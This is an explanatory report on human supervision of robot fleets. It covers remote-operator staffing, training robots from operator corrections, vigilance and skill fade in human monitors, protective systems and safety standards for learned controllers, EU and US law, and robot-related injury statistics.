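In a hypothetical example, 50 robots each need help 3 times an hour, and each request takes an operator 30 seconds. This creates 50 × 3 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 1.25 operator-hours of work every hour, so a single operator would keep falling further behind.

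Two operators can keep up, but requests arrive irregularly, so some have to wait. The standard queueing model assumes that requests arrive at random and that handling times vary widely around their average. It gives the mean wait as:

mean wait = chance of having to wait × handling time ÷ (operators − workload)

With two operators, 48 percent of requests have to wait, so the mean wait is 0.48 × 30 ÷ 0.75, or about 19 seconds.

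| Operators | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Robot-hours lost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 48% | 19 s | 2.05 |
| 3 | 42% | 16% | 3 s | 1.36 |
| 4 | 31% | 4% | 0.5 s | 1.27 |

The last column includes the 30 seconds of handling. A third operator saves 0.69 robot-hours, or about 41 minutes of robot time, every hour. That is worthwhile if an hour of the operator's time costs less than the value of what a robot produces in 41 minutes. A fourth saves less than six minutes of robot time every hour. Keeping three people on duty day and night takes about 13 full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness.

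Larger operations need fewer operators per robot, because a busy moment at one site often coincides with a quiet one at another. Ten sites like this one would need 30 operators if each had its own three. A shared centre for all 500 robots could keep the mean wait to about 2 seconds with 16 operators.

Suppliers publish ratios of robots to people but seldom the data that support them. According to Plus One Robotics' blog, a crew chief can control "20 or more robots", and a description of a video tour by the company gives a figure of up to 50. The higher figure is plausible. At six seconds per request, a crew chief who is busy 60 percent of the time can answer 360 requests an hour, or about 7 from each of 50 robots. The mean wait would be 9 seconds. Each robot would have to make about 200 picks between requests, which means succeeding without help around 99.5 percent of the time.

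Gomez-Terry's target of at least an hour between interventions is much stricter. If each of the 50 robots needed help only once an hour, helping them all would take a crew chief five minutes an hour, and one person could serve several hundred robots. Either Plus One's robots need help much more often than once an hour, or the target refers to stops that need someone on site.

The figures for Telexistence are hard to reconcile. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* reports that operators step in about 4 percent of the time. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* reports that one operator supervises up to 50 robots. If 4 percent is a share of operating time, 50 robots would need two operators on average. The percentage may refer to tasks instead, or one operator may supervise 50 robots only at quiet times. Low pay gives the company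 less reason to limit the number of operators. The workers in Manila earn $250 to $315 a month, while Holistic News puts the average Japanese minimum wage at nearly $2,400.

Vecna advertises a "local assist rate" below 1 percent, and MarketScale's *Pivotal Orchestration* reports that Vecna's command centre resolves 96 percent of problems remotely. The figures probably have different denominators, since resolving 96 percent of problems remotely would leave up to 4 percent for people on site. A buyer would learn more from the number of site visits per robot per week.

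Waymo's driverless taxis are a useful comparison because the company has published both its fleet size and the number of remote agents on duty. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The agents answer specific requests and do not watch the vehicles continuously. The ratio doesn't apply to warehouses, where the requests and the consequences of a bad answer are different.

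### When many robots ask at once

The queueing model assumes that robots run into trouble independently of one another. A faulty software update breaks this assumption, because every robot that receives it may start failing within minutes. New packaging has a similar effect. Nieves says that even a system that had learned every product in a warehouse would run by itself for only about two days before a product arrived in a new wrapper, and every robot that handles that product would then encounter the wrapper.

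Suppose all 50 robots in the example stop at the same moment. Two operators can answer the first two requests immediately and another two every 30 seconds. The last two robots wait 12 minutes, and the mean wait is 6 minutes instead of 19 seconds. A third operator reduces the mean to about 4 minutes, still far above the 3 seconds in the table.

A lasting problem is worse than a single burst of requests. Three operators can answer 360 requests an hour, so if new packaging raises each robot's rate from 3 to 12 requests per running hour, they can keep only about 30 robots running. The other 20 stand still at any given time, and the queue clears only when somebody fixes the cause.

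*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) analyses staffing for requests that arrive in batches. It considers remote help for driverless cars, where software simulates several possible futures for an uncertain car and sends each to a different person, so one car creates many jobs at once. The paper shows that, for large batches, the queue jumps when a batch arrives, then shrinks as people finish the jobs.

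When requests arrive in batches, a manager also has to choose whether at least part of each new batch should get an immediate answer or all of it should. The two goals are identical when requests arrive one at a time. Answering a whole batch immediately requires at least as many free operators as there are requests in it. If a batch can include the whole fleet, the centre needs one operator per robot, which removes the advantage of sharing operators.

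Waymo had such a batch in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and requests came faster than staff could answer them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the delays added to congestion in some places and that the company temporarily suspended service in the area. Waymo then began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they would ask less often, but it did not announce more staff.

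Warehouses can apply the same idea by having the software offer one operator's answer, such as where to grip a new wrapper, to every robot that handles that wrapper. A site can install an update on five robots first, which limits the initial burst to five requests. It can also send the affected product to manual stations until engineers have fixed the problem. Nieves told Robotics & Automation News (2025) that remote supervision lets warehouses absorb sudden increases in volume without hiring. That is true of extra parcels of familiar types, but a shared centre's customers may all be busiest in the same weeks before Christmas, so the centre should plan for their combined peak.

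### Turning corrections into training data

Each answer from an operator can also help train the robot. The standard method is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. It is meant to stop the small errors of imitation learning from building up. If a controller errs in a fraction ε of familiar situations and each error can lead to more, its expected number of errors over T steps can grow as fast as ε × T². With an error rate of 0.1 percent and 100 steps, that is up to 10 errors.

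Engineers using DAgger let the robot run, record the situations it reaches, and have an expert supply the right action for each. They add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain the controller and repeat. Because the controller learns from its own mistakes, the number of errors can grow in proportion to ε × T if a single mistake is not too hard to recover from. In the example, that would be around 0.1 errors.

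Asking an expert about every moment would take far too long, so practical versions collect only some corrections. In one kind, a person watches the robot and takes over when necessary. This doesn't suit a large fleet, because people get tired and cannot watch many robots at once. In the other kind, the robot signals a person when it needs help.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to many robots that share a few supervisors. The software gives every robot a priority score and sends each free supervisor to the robot with the highest score. A supervisor stays for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching. The researchers' preferred rule puts stuck robots first, then those whose controllers are most uncertain, then those most likely to get stuck soon. At first, however, it leaves stuck robots where they are, because an untrained robot would soon get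 stuck again and the supervisors' time is better spent demonstrating the task.

Hoque and colleagues measure the result by the return on human effort:

return = (supervisors ÷ robots) × successes ÷ (1 + human time spent helping)

With 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors, their rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The simulated supervisors were programs that never tired or hesitated. In a physical test, two people supervised four arms that pushed blocks around, and the advantage was small. One likely reason is that the robots' uncertainty was a poor guide to when they needed help. When a block can be pushed from either of two sides, people's demonstrations differ and the controller appears uncertain, although either choice would work.

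The method also assumes that people can switch between robots instantly, with full knowledge of each one's situation, and that all supervisors act alike. *IIFL* (2023) drops the last assumption and assumes instead that each supervisor does the task differently. In a warehouse, one crew chief may prefer the largest parcel and another the highest.

Companies use corrections in different ways. Brightpick records every one, including the picks people make by hand at its stations while cameras film them. Ocado's picking arms learn to copy human-led picking for complex items, and a "remote pilot" handles rare exceptions, according to Ocado Intelligent Automation's *Robotic Pick*. Plus One's staff select and label the corrections before training. Nieves doesn't want the software to learn from every correction. If a box bursts, for instance, the robot might learn to put the loose contents on the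 conveyor one by one, and they would cause trouble in sorting equipment designed for parcels.

A correction made with a click shows which parcel to choose but not how to move the arm. Correcting by remote control records the whole movement but takes longer. A careless correction of either kind can do lasting damage because it may become a training example.

### Recova's falling need for help

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses DAgger to teach robots to recover from failures as well as to do their tasks. Each robot has two learned controllers, both fine-tuned from the vision-language-action model π0.5. One performs the task, such as stacking rings on a peg, and the other carries out recovery instructions, such as "push the stuck ring down". A vision-language model monitors the cameras, decides when to switch to recovery, and checks afterwards that the task can continue. If no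 recovery works, a person demonstrates one. After two human interventions in a row, the person demonstrates the whole task.

Successful runs and task demonstrations go into one training set, and recoveries go into the other. The researchers ran 20 trials of each of four tabletop tasks.

| Version | Successes in 80 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before corrections | 19 | 23.8% |
| After DAgger training | 62 | 77.5% |
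| With recovery skills as well | 70 | 87.5% |

Training on corrections clearly helped. Recovery skills added only eight successes, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

The most striking result came from drawing a mahjong tile, where people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of data collection and in none of seven in the fourth. If the need for help had not changed, a drop this extreme would occur only about once in 800 cases. But seven episodes are too few to show that the robots no longer needed help. A robot that needs help in 35 percent of episodes would complete seven without it about 5 percent of the time.

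In a later 14-minute session, four robots attempted 31 episodes and the task controller completed 22 of them. A person was in control for 11 percent of the robots' combined time, or 44 percent of one person's time, so a single operator could not have served many more robots. Factory robots would need help much less often, but each correction would teach them about rarer problems than the last. As the easy failures disappear, the remaining requests are likely to be more difficult.

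### Attention to rare faults

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to people. The operator must then watch for failures and take over when one occurs. People cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and knowledge of the current situation that people acquire by controlling the process themselves. The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

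The argument applies to some jobs with robots more than others. A crew chief responds to a beep, so the job doesn't require noticing that something is wrong. An inspector looking for damaged goods among thousands of undamaged ones has no such signal, and neither does anyone who is supposed to notice that a robot's picks are getting worse.

Experiments support Bainbridge's concern about monitoring. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do two flight-simulator tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about 82 percent when it alternated between high and low. The problem disappeared when watching the gauges was their only task. A floor worker who supervises a robot between other duties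 is closer to the participants who had several tasks.

People also miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when they are looking for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to find tools among other objects on a cluttered background. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

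This effect can change the best setting for an inspection machine. In the earlier invented example, the people who re-checked the detector's flagged parts recognised every defect. About a tenth of the flagged parts were defective with the lower threshold, and about half were with the higher one. The table applies the miss rates from Wolfe's experiment to those people.

| Per 100,000 parts | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
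|---|---|---|
| Cost if people miss nothing | $749 | $2,095 |
| Flagged defects that people miss | 16 | 6 |
| Cost including those defects, at $200 each | $3,917 | $3,355 |

The higher threshold is now cheaper. The detector misses more defects, but the people who re-check its alarms miss fewer. Factory inspectors may do better or worse than students in a laboratory, so a factory would have to measure its own miss rates before changing the threshold.

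Haste explains part of the effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. They had often pressed "nothing there" out of habit and realised the mistake a moment later. An undo button could therefore be a cheap and useful addition to an inspection station. It is not a complete solution, because later experiments with harder images of luggage still found many missed targets.

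A more recent study, *Lean Back or Lean In?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), used a factory task in which 42 people searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot had apparently checked and marked. The robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while those who followed the robot found 3.3. Both groups examined almost the whole board and reported high effort, so a supervisor who only watched them work would probably not have noticed the difference. The participants were not professional inspectors, and the session was much shorter than a working shift.

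### Skills that people seldom use

How much practice operators get depends on how the company organises the work. In the staffing example with three operators, each answers about 400 requests in an eight-hour shift. If one request in 200 needs remote control of the arm, an operator practises that skill twice a shift. If the robots come to need help a tenth as often and nothing else changes, the operator practises once a week. If the company then gives each operator ten times as many robots, practice returns to twice a shift. A shared remote centre can keep its operators in practice this way, but a site with five robots can't do the same for its maintenance engineer.

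Mental skills may fade before manual ones. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. The factory equivalent would be a technician who can still solder a cable but can no longer work out why the robot keeps missing the hole.

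Evidence from real work comes mainly from other fields. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it afterwards. They may have lost some of their skill, but the study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload could also explain the fall.

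### Test cases, rotation and practice

Seeded test cases are images of known problems that a supervisor mixes in with the real work. Airports use them to test security staff by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of bags. The best experimental support for using them comes from *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007). After a short burst of training with many targets and immediate feedback, people continued to search well while targets were rare. Several other attempts to make people more careful failed.

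A remote centre could do this with little extra work by adding one recorded problem to every 20 requests. An operator who answers 50 requests an hour would get two or three test cases in that time, which would take little more than a minute in total at 30 seconds each. The answers would also give an error rate for the operators, which Plus One's accounts of its crew chiefs lack. Thirty test cases without a miss would support a claim that operators detect at least 90 percent of problems. The cases have to vary, or operators will learn to recognise the tests.

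Rotation has weaker support. European rules normally limit airport staff to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, which is consistent with Bainbridge's half-hour limit. But in *Why Stop After 20 Minutes?* (2020), Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger found no clear loss of detection among professional screeners over an hour of simulated work, although breaks made them feel less distressed. Rotation may still be worthwhile for comfort, and it lets inspectors practise other tasks, but a factory should not assume that rotation will improve defect detection.

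Manual practice is better supported by evidence. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or use a simulator if that is impossible. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a similar idea in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. They returned an automated monitoring task to participants for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and the participants detected more of the automation's failures afterwards.

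At Neuromeka's pace of 141 seconds per motor, soldering ten motors by hand each shift would take a worker about 24 minutes. That would maintain the manual skill and remind the worker what a good joint looks like. If Casner's results apply to factories, though, maintenance staff may benefit more from practising diagnosis, such as by finding a fault a colleague has deliberately introduced while the cell is out of production.

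## Protective systems, standards and law for workers' safety

People who clear jams often have to reach into the space where a robot moves. The equipment that keeps the robot from hitting them is normally separate from the learned controller. Neuromeka has tried a learned safety monitor on its motor line but describes it as a research prototype. From January 2027, European law will require an outside body to assess protective functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", a term the law does not define. Most recorded robot-related deaths involved conventional robots. A US study found 41 deaths over 26 years, at least 24 of them during maintenance.

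### Protection outside the learned controller

A protective function is safety-rated if engineers have assessed its probability of dangerous failure against a functional-safety standard. A dangerous failure leaves people unprotected, for instance when a scanner stops detecting them. If the scanner detects someone who isn't there, the robot stops needlessly, which reduces output but hurts nobody.

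The simplest protection is a fence with a switch that stops the robot when somebody opens the gate. Where parts must pass through an opening, a light curtain sends a row of beams across it, and the robot stops if anything breaks a beam. A safety laser scanner sweeps a flat area, usually near the floor, and checks whether anything has entered zones engineers have defined. To enforce a speed limit, the safety controller reads the position sensors in the arm's joints and cuts the motor power if the arm moves too fast.

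Whatever the controller commands, all of these trigger a protective stop, an automatic halt after which work can resume. If a learned controller misclassifies a worker's sleeve as a plastic bag and reaches for it, the scanner can trigger a stop without detecting the error, because it responds only to how close the worker is. The factory can also retrain the controller without reassessing the protective functions, as long as the arm stays within the speed, reach and load assumed in the original assessment.

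Stopping a machine can itself cause harm. A suction gripper may drop its load when the power goes off, and an arm that stops while pressing a hand against a table keeps the hand trapped. Engineers therefore have to decide both when and how each machine should stop.

### Keeping a safe distance

A robot without a fence can protect people by stopping before they reach it, a method called speed and separation monitoring. The robot has to stop whenever a person comes closer than a protective distance, which Kim and colleagues calculate with a formula from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066:

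distance = human speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot speed × reaction time + braking distance + intrusion allowance + position uncertainty

The person keeps walking or reaching until the robot has stopped. The robot moves at full speed while the system reacts, then travels a little further as it brakes. The intrusion allowance is the distance a hand might reach into the monitored space before the sensor detects it. Position uncertainty covers errors in locating the robot and the person.

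The first column of numbers below uses Neuromeka's published values and an assumed robot speed of 0.5 metres per second. The other two columns are invented examples for a heavier arm that takes 0.4 seconds to stop from 1.5 metres per second. In all three columns, the person moves at 2 metres per second and the reaction time is 0.1 seconds.

| Part of the distance | Neuromeka's arm at 0.5 m/s | Heavy arm at 1.5 m/s | Heavy arm slowed to 0.25 m/s |
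|---|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 22 cm | 100 cm | 33 cm |
| Robot's travel during reaction | 5 cm | 15 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Braking distance | 0.5 cm | 30 cm | 0.8 cm |
| Intrusion allowance | 21 cm | 21 cm | 21 cm |
| Position uncertainty | 5.1 cm | 5.1 cm | 5.1 cm |
| Total | 54 cm | 171 cm | 63 cm |

For the heavy arm, more than half of the required distance allows for the person's movement, so a shorter stopping time helps more than a more precise sensor. Slowing the arm before anyone gets close shrinks the distance by almost two thirds. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* points out that the required distance changes all the time because it depends on the speed and direction of both the robot and the person.

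Neuromeka's values look optimistic. Its stopping time is 0.01 seconds, and stopping that quickly from 0.5 metres per second requires a deceleration of about five times gravity. If the arm needed 0.1 seconds, the distance would grow from 54 to about 74 cm. The reaction time of 0.1 seconds also does not exceed one cycle of the monitor, which leaves no time for processing if a person steps in just after a scan.

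A factory can apply the same idea with different equipment. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* compares three designs for a robot that fastens collars on aircraft fuselages: one with a fence, one with fixed sensors, and one with a safety zone that moves with the robot. A fence takes up floor space but doesn't require estimating how fast anyone is moving.

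### Limiting the force of contact

The alternative is to allow contact but keep it too gentle to injure anyone. This method, called power and force limiting, is common for light collaborative arms. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, explains that the rules distinguish two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the robot pushes a body part that can move away. In quasi-static contact, it traps the body part against something.

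Kim and colleagues checked their robot's motions against energy limits from a research framework called SARA, using the reduced speed at which the robot moves when someone is nearby. The right arm's peak energy was 0.295 joules, about the energy of a 300 g object after falling 10 cm. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the values in the last column can be calculated from their figures.

| Body part | Energy limit | Share of limit at reduced speed | Share of limit at full speed |
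|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 J | 268% | 547% |
| Hand | 0.49 J | 60% | 123% |
| Lower arm | 1.30 J | 23% | 46% |
| Upper arm | 1.50 J | 20% | 40% |
| Chest | 1.60 J | 18% | 38% |

At full speed, the arm would hit a hand harder than the limit allows. The hand is therefore safe only if the monitor detects the person and slows the arm before contact, so the two methods are not independent in this cell.

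The researchers consider contact with the face unlikely because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor. But a worker who bends down to look at a solder joint could bring their face within reach. Cutting the reduced speed from 70 to about 43 percent of normal would lower the energy to the limit for the face, and would only require changing a setting.

These limits apply to blunt contact where the person can move away. They do not cover clamping, and one of Neuromeka's arms holds a soldering iron, which can burn skin even with light contact.

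### Neuromeka's learned safety monitor

The monitor in the Neuromeka cell uses a lidar mounted at one corner to measure distances with laser light. The lidar records points where the light met a surface. Software sorts these points into cubes 5 cm across and labels each occupied cube as robot, tool or obstacle, based on the known position of the arm. Ten times a second, a neural network estimates which cubes a person or other outside object occupies, including some that are blocked from the lidar's view.

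A stop zone covers the robot's workspace, and a slow-down zone extends 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the edge of the table. If the network predicts that more than 0.1 percent of the stop zone is occupied, the arm stops. If only the slow-down zone exceeds that level, the arm slows to 70 percent of its normal speed.

The stop zone contains 8,910 cubes according to the published dimensions, so the arm stops when nine of them, just over a litre in total, appear occupied. A forearm would probably trigger the stop, but two or three fingers might not. The slow-down zone also gives little warning, since a hand moving at 2 metres per second crosses 0.3 m in 0.15 seconds, which allows only one or two updates.

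The researchers trained the network mainly in simulation, with moving boxes in place of people. At first it reported obstacles where there were none, partly because the simulation left out details such as cables and gripped motors. They then added about seven minutes of lidar data from the real cell, recorded with nobody nearby and labelled as free of obstacles. This reduced false alarms, but none of the real-world training data included a person.

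To measure how much protection slows production, Kim and colleagues recorded the cell while it made ten motors with workers present, then replayed the data with different protective rules. Their monitor lengthened production time by 9 percent compared with no protection. A conventional rule, which stopped the robot whenever the lidar detected anything within 0.2 m of the table, lengthened it by 23 percent. A version with stop zones that grew and shrank with the speed of each part of the arm lengthened it by 11 percent.

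These tests measured lost time and collision energy, but not how often the monitor misses a person. The factory run adds little evidence on misses because workers came to load or unload the cell only about two dozen times. Even if the monitor detected every visit, its true miss rate could still be as high as 12 percent. Kim and colleagues state that certification would need much more rigorous validation. The arms also stop when they sense a collision, so the monitor was not the only protection.

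### Whether a learned function should protect people

The best argument for learned protection is that conventional sensors are often too crude for a shared workspace. Neuromeka first tried distance rules and found that they caused many false alarms in its cluttered cell. Frequent needless stops reduce output and give workers a reason to disable the sensor, which leaves them less protected.

A learned system could also adjust a robot's speed to the people near it. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that engineers typically fix a robot's speed for the most dangerous collision possible at its workplace. The framework instead uses neural networks to locate people, then lets the robot move as fast as the rules allow at that moment. The robot could move faster when it might touch a person's forearm than when it might touch their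 face.

Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) that safety systems should be independent of the AI that steers a robot. The main difficulty with a learned protective function is showing that it fails rarely enough. If somebody approaches a robot four times an hour, the usual limit of one dangerous failure per million hours allows about one missed approach in four million, a rate far too low to verify by testing.

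Conventional safety devices often rely on duplicate circuits that check each other, but duplicating a neural network helps much less if both copies make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two networks misses a person in one of every 1,000 approaches. If their misses are independent, both miss the person in one approach in a million. If a tenth of each network's misses have a common cause, such as a dark coat that reflects little laser light, both miss the person in about one approach in 10,000. Two networks trained on the same data are likely to have some misses in common.

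A broken scanner can usually detect its own fault and stop the robot. This safeguard doesn't work when a network fails to detect a person, because the network's output still looks normal.

A factory could get some of the benefit without relying on the network for protection. A learned monitor would watch a large area and slow the robot early, while a certified scanner would stop it at the protective distance for its current speed. For the heavy arm in the example, slowing early would reduce that distance from 171 cm to 63 cm. If the network missed someone, the arm would still be moving fast, so the scanner would stop it at the longer distance. This works only if a safety-rated function measures the arm's speed and the network can never raise the limit. On present evidence, this design is much easier to defend than one that relies on the network alone.

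### Technical standards

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, including emergency and protective stops, limits on motion and protection against unexpected starts (iTeh Standards, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*). Part 2 covers complete applications and workcells, and now incorporates ISO/TS 15066, including its rules on separation and contact. The Slovak edition of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) replaces the previous version of Part 2 from 31 March 2027.

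The revision also changed how reliable each protective function must be. Standards grade these functions by performance level, from a to e, and level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. According to the sensor maker SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*, the previous edition often required level d regardless of the robot or its task, whereas the new one sets the level for each function according to the risk. A small, slow arm may therefore need simpler protection, but a learned function must still reach the level its task requires.

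ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, which include many of the robots that carry goods in warehouses. It deals with brakes, speed control, the detection of people and the areas where the trucks run. An area that is safe for one truck may not be safe for another that is heavier or takes longer to stop.

Humanoids need different rules because cutting the power to a robot that balances on two legs makes it fall over. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance. A simple interim solution is to keep people out of the area where a humanoid works, but this removes one of the reasons for buying a robot shaped to fit workplaces designed for people.

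The closest guidance on AI in protective functions generally is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes: those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. ISO and IEC have been preparing a series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to set requirements.

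### European law after July 2026

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace a directive from 2006. It states that no fault in a control system's hardware or logic may lead to a hazardous situation, and that a machine that learns may not change its own settings if the change could be dangerous.

Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy must meet additional requirements. They must stay within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. They must also record data on safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must make it possible to keep those data for a year. According to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from the farm-machinery association CEMA, autonomous mobile machines must also travel safely within a defined area, using either physical borders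 or obstacle detection.

If a self-evolving system performs a safety function, its manufacturer needs a third-party assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists such systems among the higher-risk categories, alongside vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. Ordinary devices that detect people are on a different list, and their manufacturers have a wider choice of assessment procedures.

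The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The term could cover only systems that keep learning after the sale, or it could also cover networks that engineers trained once and then froze, such as Neuromeka's monitor. Intertek (2025) warns that it covers much more than many technologists expect. Intertek sells testing services, but its warning is sensible because a manufacturer that misinterprets the term may have to withdraw its product.

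The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk AI, including human oversight. Providers must design a system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and override or stop it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties and largely removed machinery from their scope.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
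| 2 December 2027 | AI Act's high-risk duties for listed uses, including some software that manages workers |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in products that remain fully under the AI Act, and the deadline for equivalent rules in machinery law |

The AI Act's human-oversight duty no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on oversight, data quality, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. Until the Commission adds them, machinery is subject to the regulation's general safety requirements, which apply from January 2027 but don't include the full oversight duty.

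The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. AI that a company uses only for automation, performance or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger people. By that test, Neuromeka's monitor qualifies and Amazon's grasp-scoring model probably doesn't. A controller that moves an arm is harder to classify, because its failure might injure someone in a cell without other protection, but not in a fenced one.

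Manufacturers wanted machinery removed from the AI Act's main regime because they would otherwise have had to assess the same machine under two laws. *AI omnibus* (2026), by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that a typical small or medium-sized company would save up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* argues that the removal is dangerous because AI now performs safety functions once handled by mechanical guards or people.

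Both sides have a point, but the outcome depends on requirements that the Commission has not yet written. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties rather than abolish them, and that the effect will depend on the final text. In August 2026 there were no harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act once these exist.

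### Rules in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. An older ISHN article, *Friskier robots can be riskier robots*, quotes the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) as saying it had no specific standards for the robotics industry. The agency relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding and on locking off power during maintenance, and on every employer's duty to remove serious recognised hazards.

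In the United States, detailed requirements for robot safety come from industry standards. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main ones: R15.06, which has been aligned with ISO 10218 since 2012, and R15.08, which covers industrial mobile robots. Companies follow them voluntarily, although a customer can require them in a contract, and OSHA can use them as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard. No outside body has to approve a learned protective function before it is sold, so the manufacturer and the employer carry more of the responsibility than they would in Europe.

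### Fatal and serious accidents

Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each matching description and identified 41 robot-related deaths. Of these, 34 involved stationary robots. In 32 cases, the robot struck the person while moving under its own power.

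At least 24 people died during maintenance. The records describe the task in 17 of these cases, and 12 of those workers were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne cites earlier investigations of similar deaths. One worker was on top of a robot looking for tools when the moulding machine started its next cycle. Another was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started moving again.

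In such cases, a better controller might not have helped, because the robot may have moved exactly as programmed. The standard protection is to cut the power and lock the switch before anyone enters the cell, but workers who enter often may skip this step. Suppose a robot runs 4,000 hours a year and jams once an hour. If workers fail to lock off the power on one visit in 100, they enter an energised cell 40 times a year. With a controller that reduces jams to a tenth, they would do so four times a year. A more reliable controller can therefore improve safety even though it has no protective function. Remote help also improves safety when it means no one has to enter the cell.

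Deaths stayed roughly constant, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while the number of robots grew. Maintenance appears in a larger share of the later cases, but the later descriptions were also more detailed, so the increase may reflect better records.

Nonfatal injuries are much more common. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mostly resulting in finger amputations or fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly resulted in leg and foot fractures. The study recommends collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities. A monitor that stops the arm only when at least a litre of space is occupied may not be sensitive enough to do this.

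Suresh and colleagues counted 1,076 robot-related compensation claims in Ohio between 2001 and 2020. About 85 percent involved no more than a week away from work. Annual claims fell by 51 percent over the period, but workplace injuries in general also fell a great deal. The researchers classify about three quarters of the claims as involving collaborative applications. That category includes welding and material handling, so the figure does not mean that three quarters of the injuries came from modern collaborative arms.

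*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 robot accidents that injured operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, more than 95 percent of them in manufacturing. None of these counts gives a rate per robot or per hour of exposure, and none separates accidents involving learned controllers from those involving conventional programs. Layne thought most of the fatal cases involved traditional industrial robots. The evidence therefore can't show whether learned control makes accidents more or less likely.

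### Injuries in robotic warehouses

Robots can also affect injuries without touching anyone, by changing the work people do. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its traditional ones. Their working paper covers more than 140 warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that severe injuries were 40 percent lower in the robotic warehouses and non-severe injuries 77 percent higher. Severe injuries were those that made people miss work, such as broken bones. Non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties instead.

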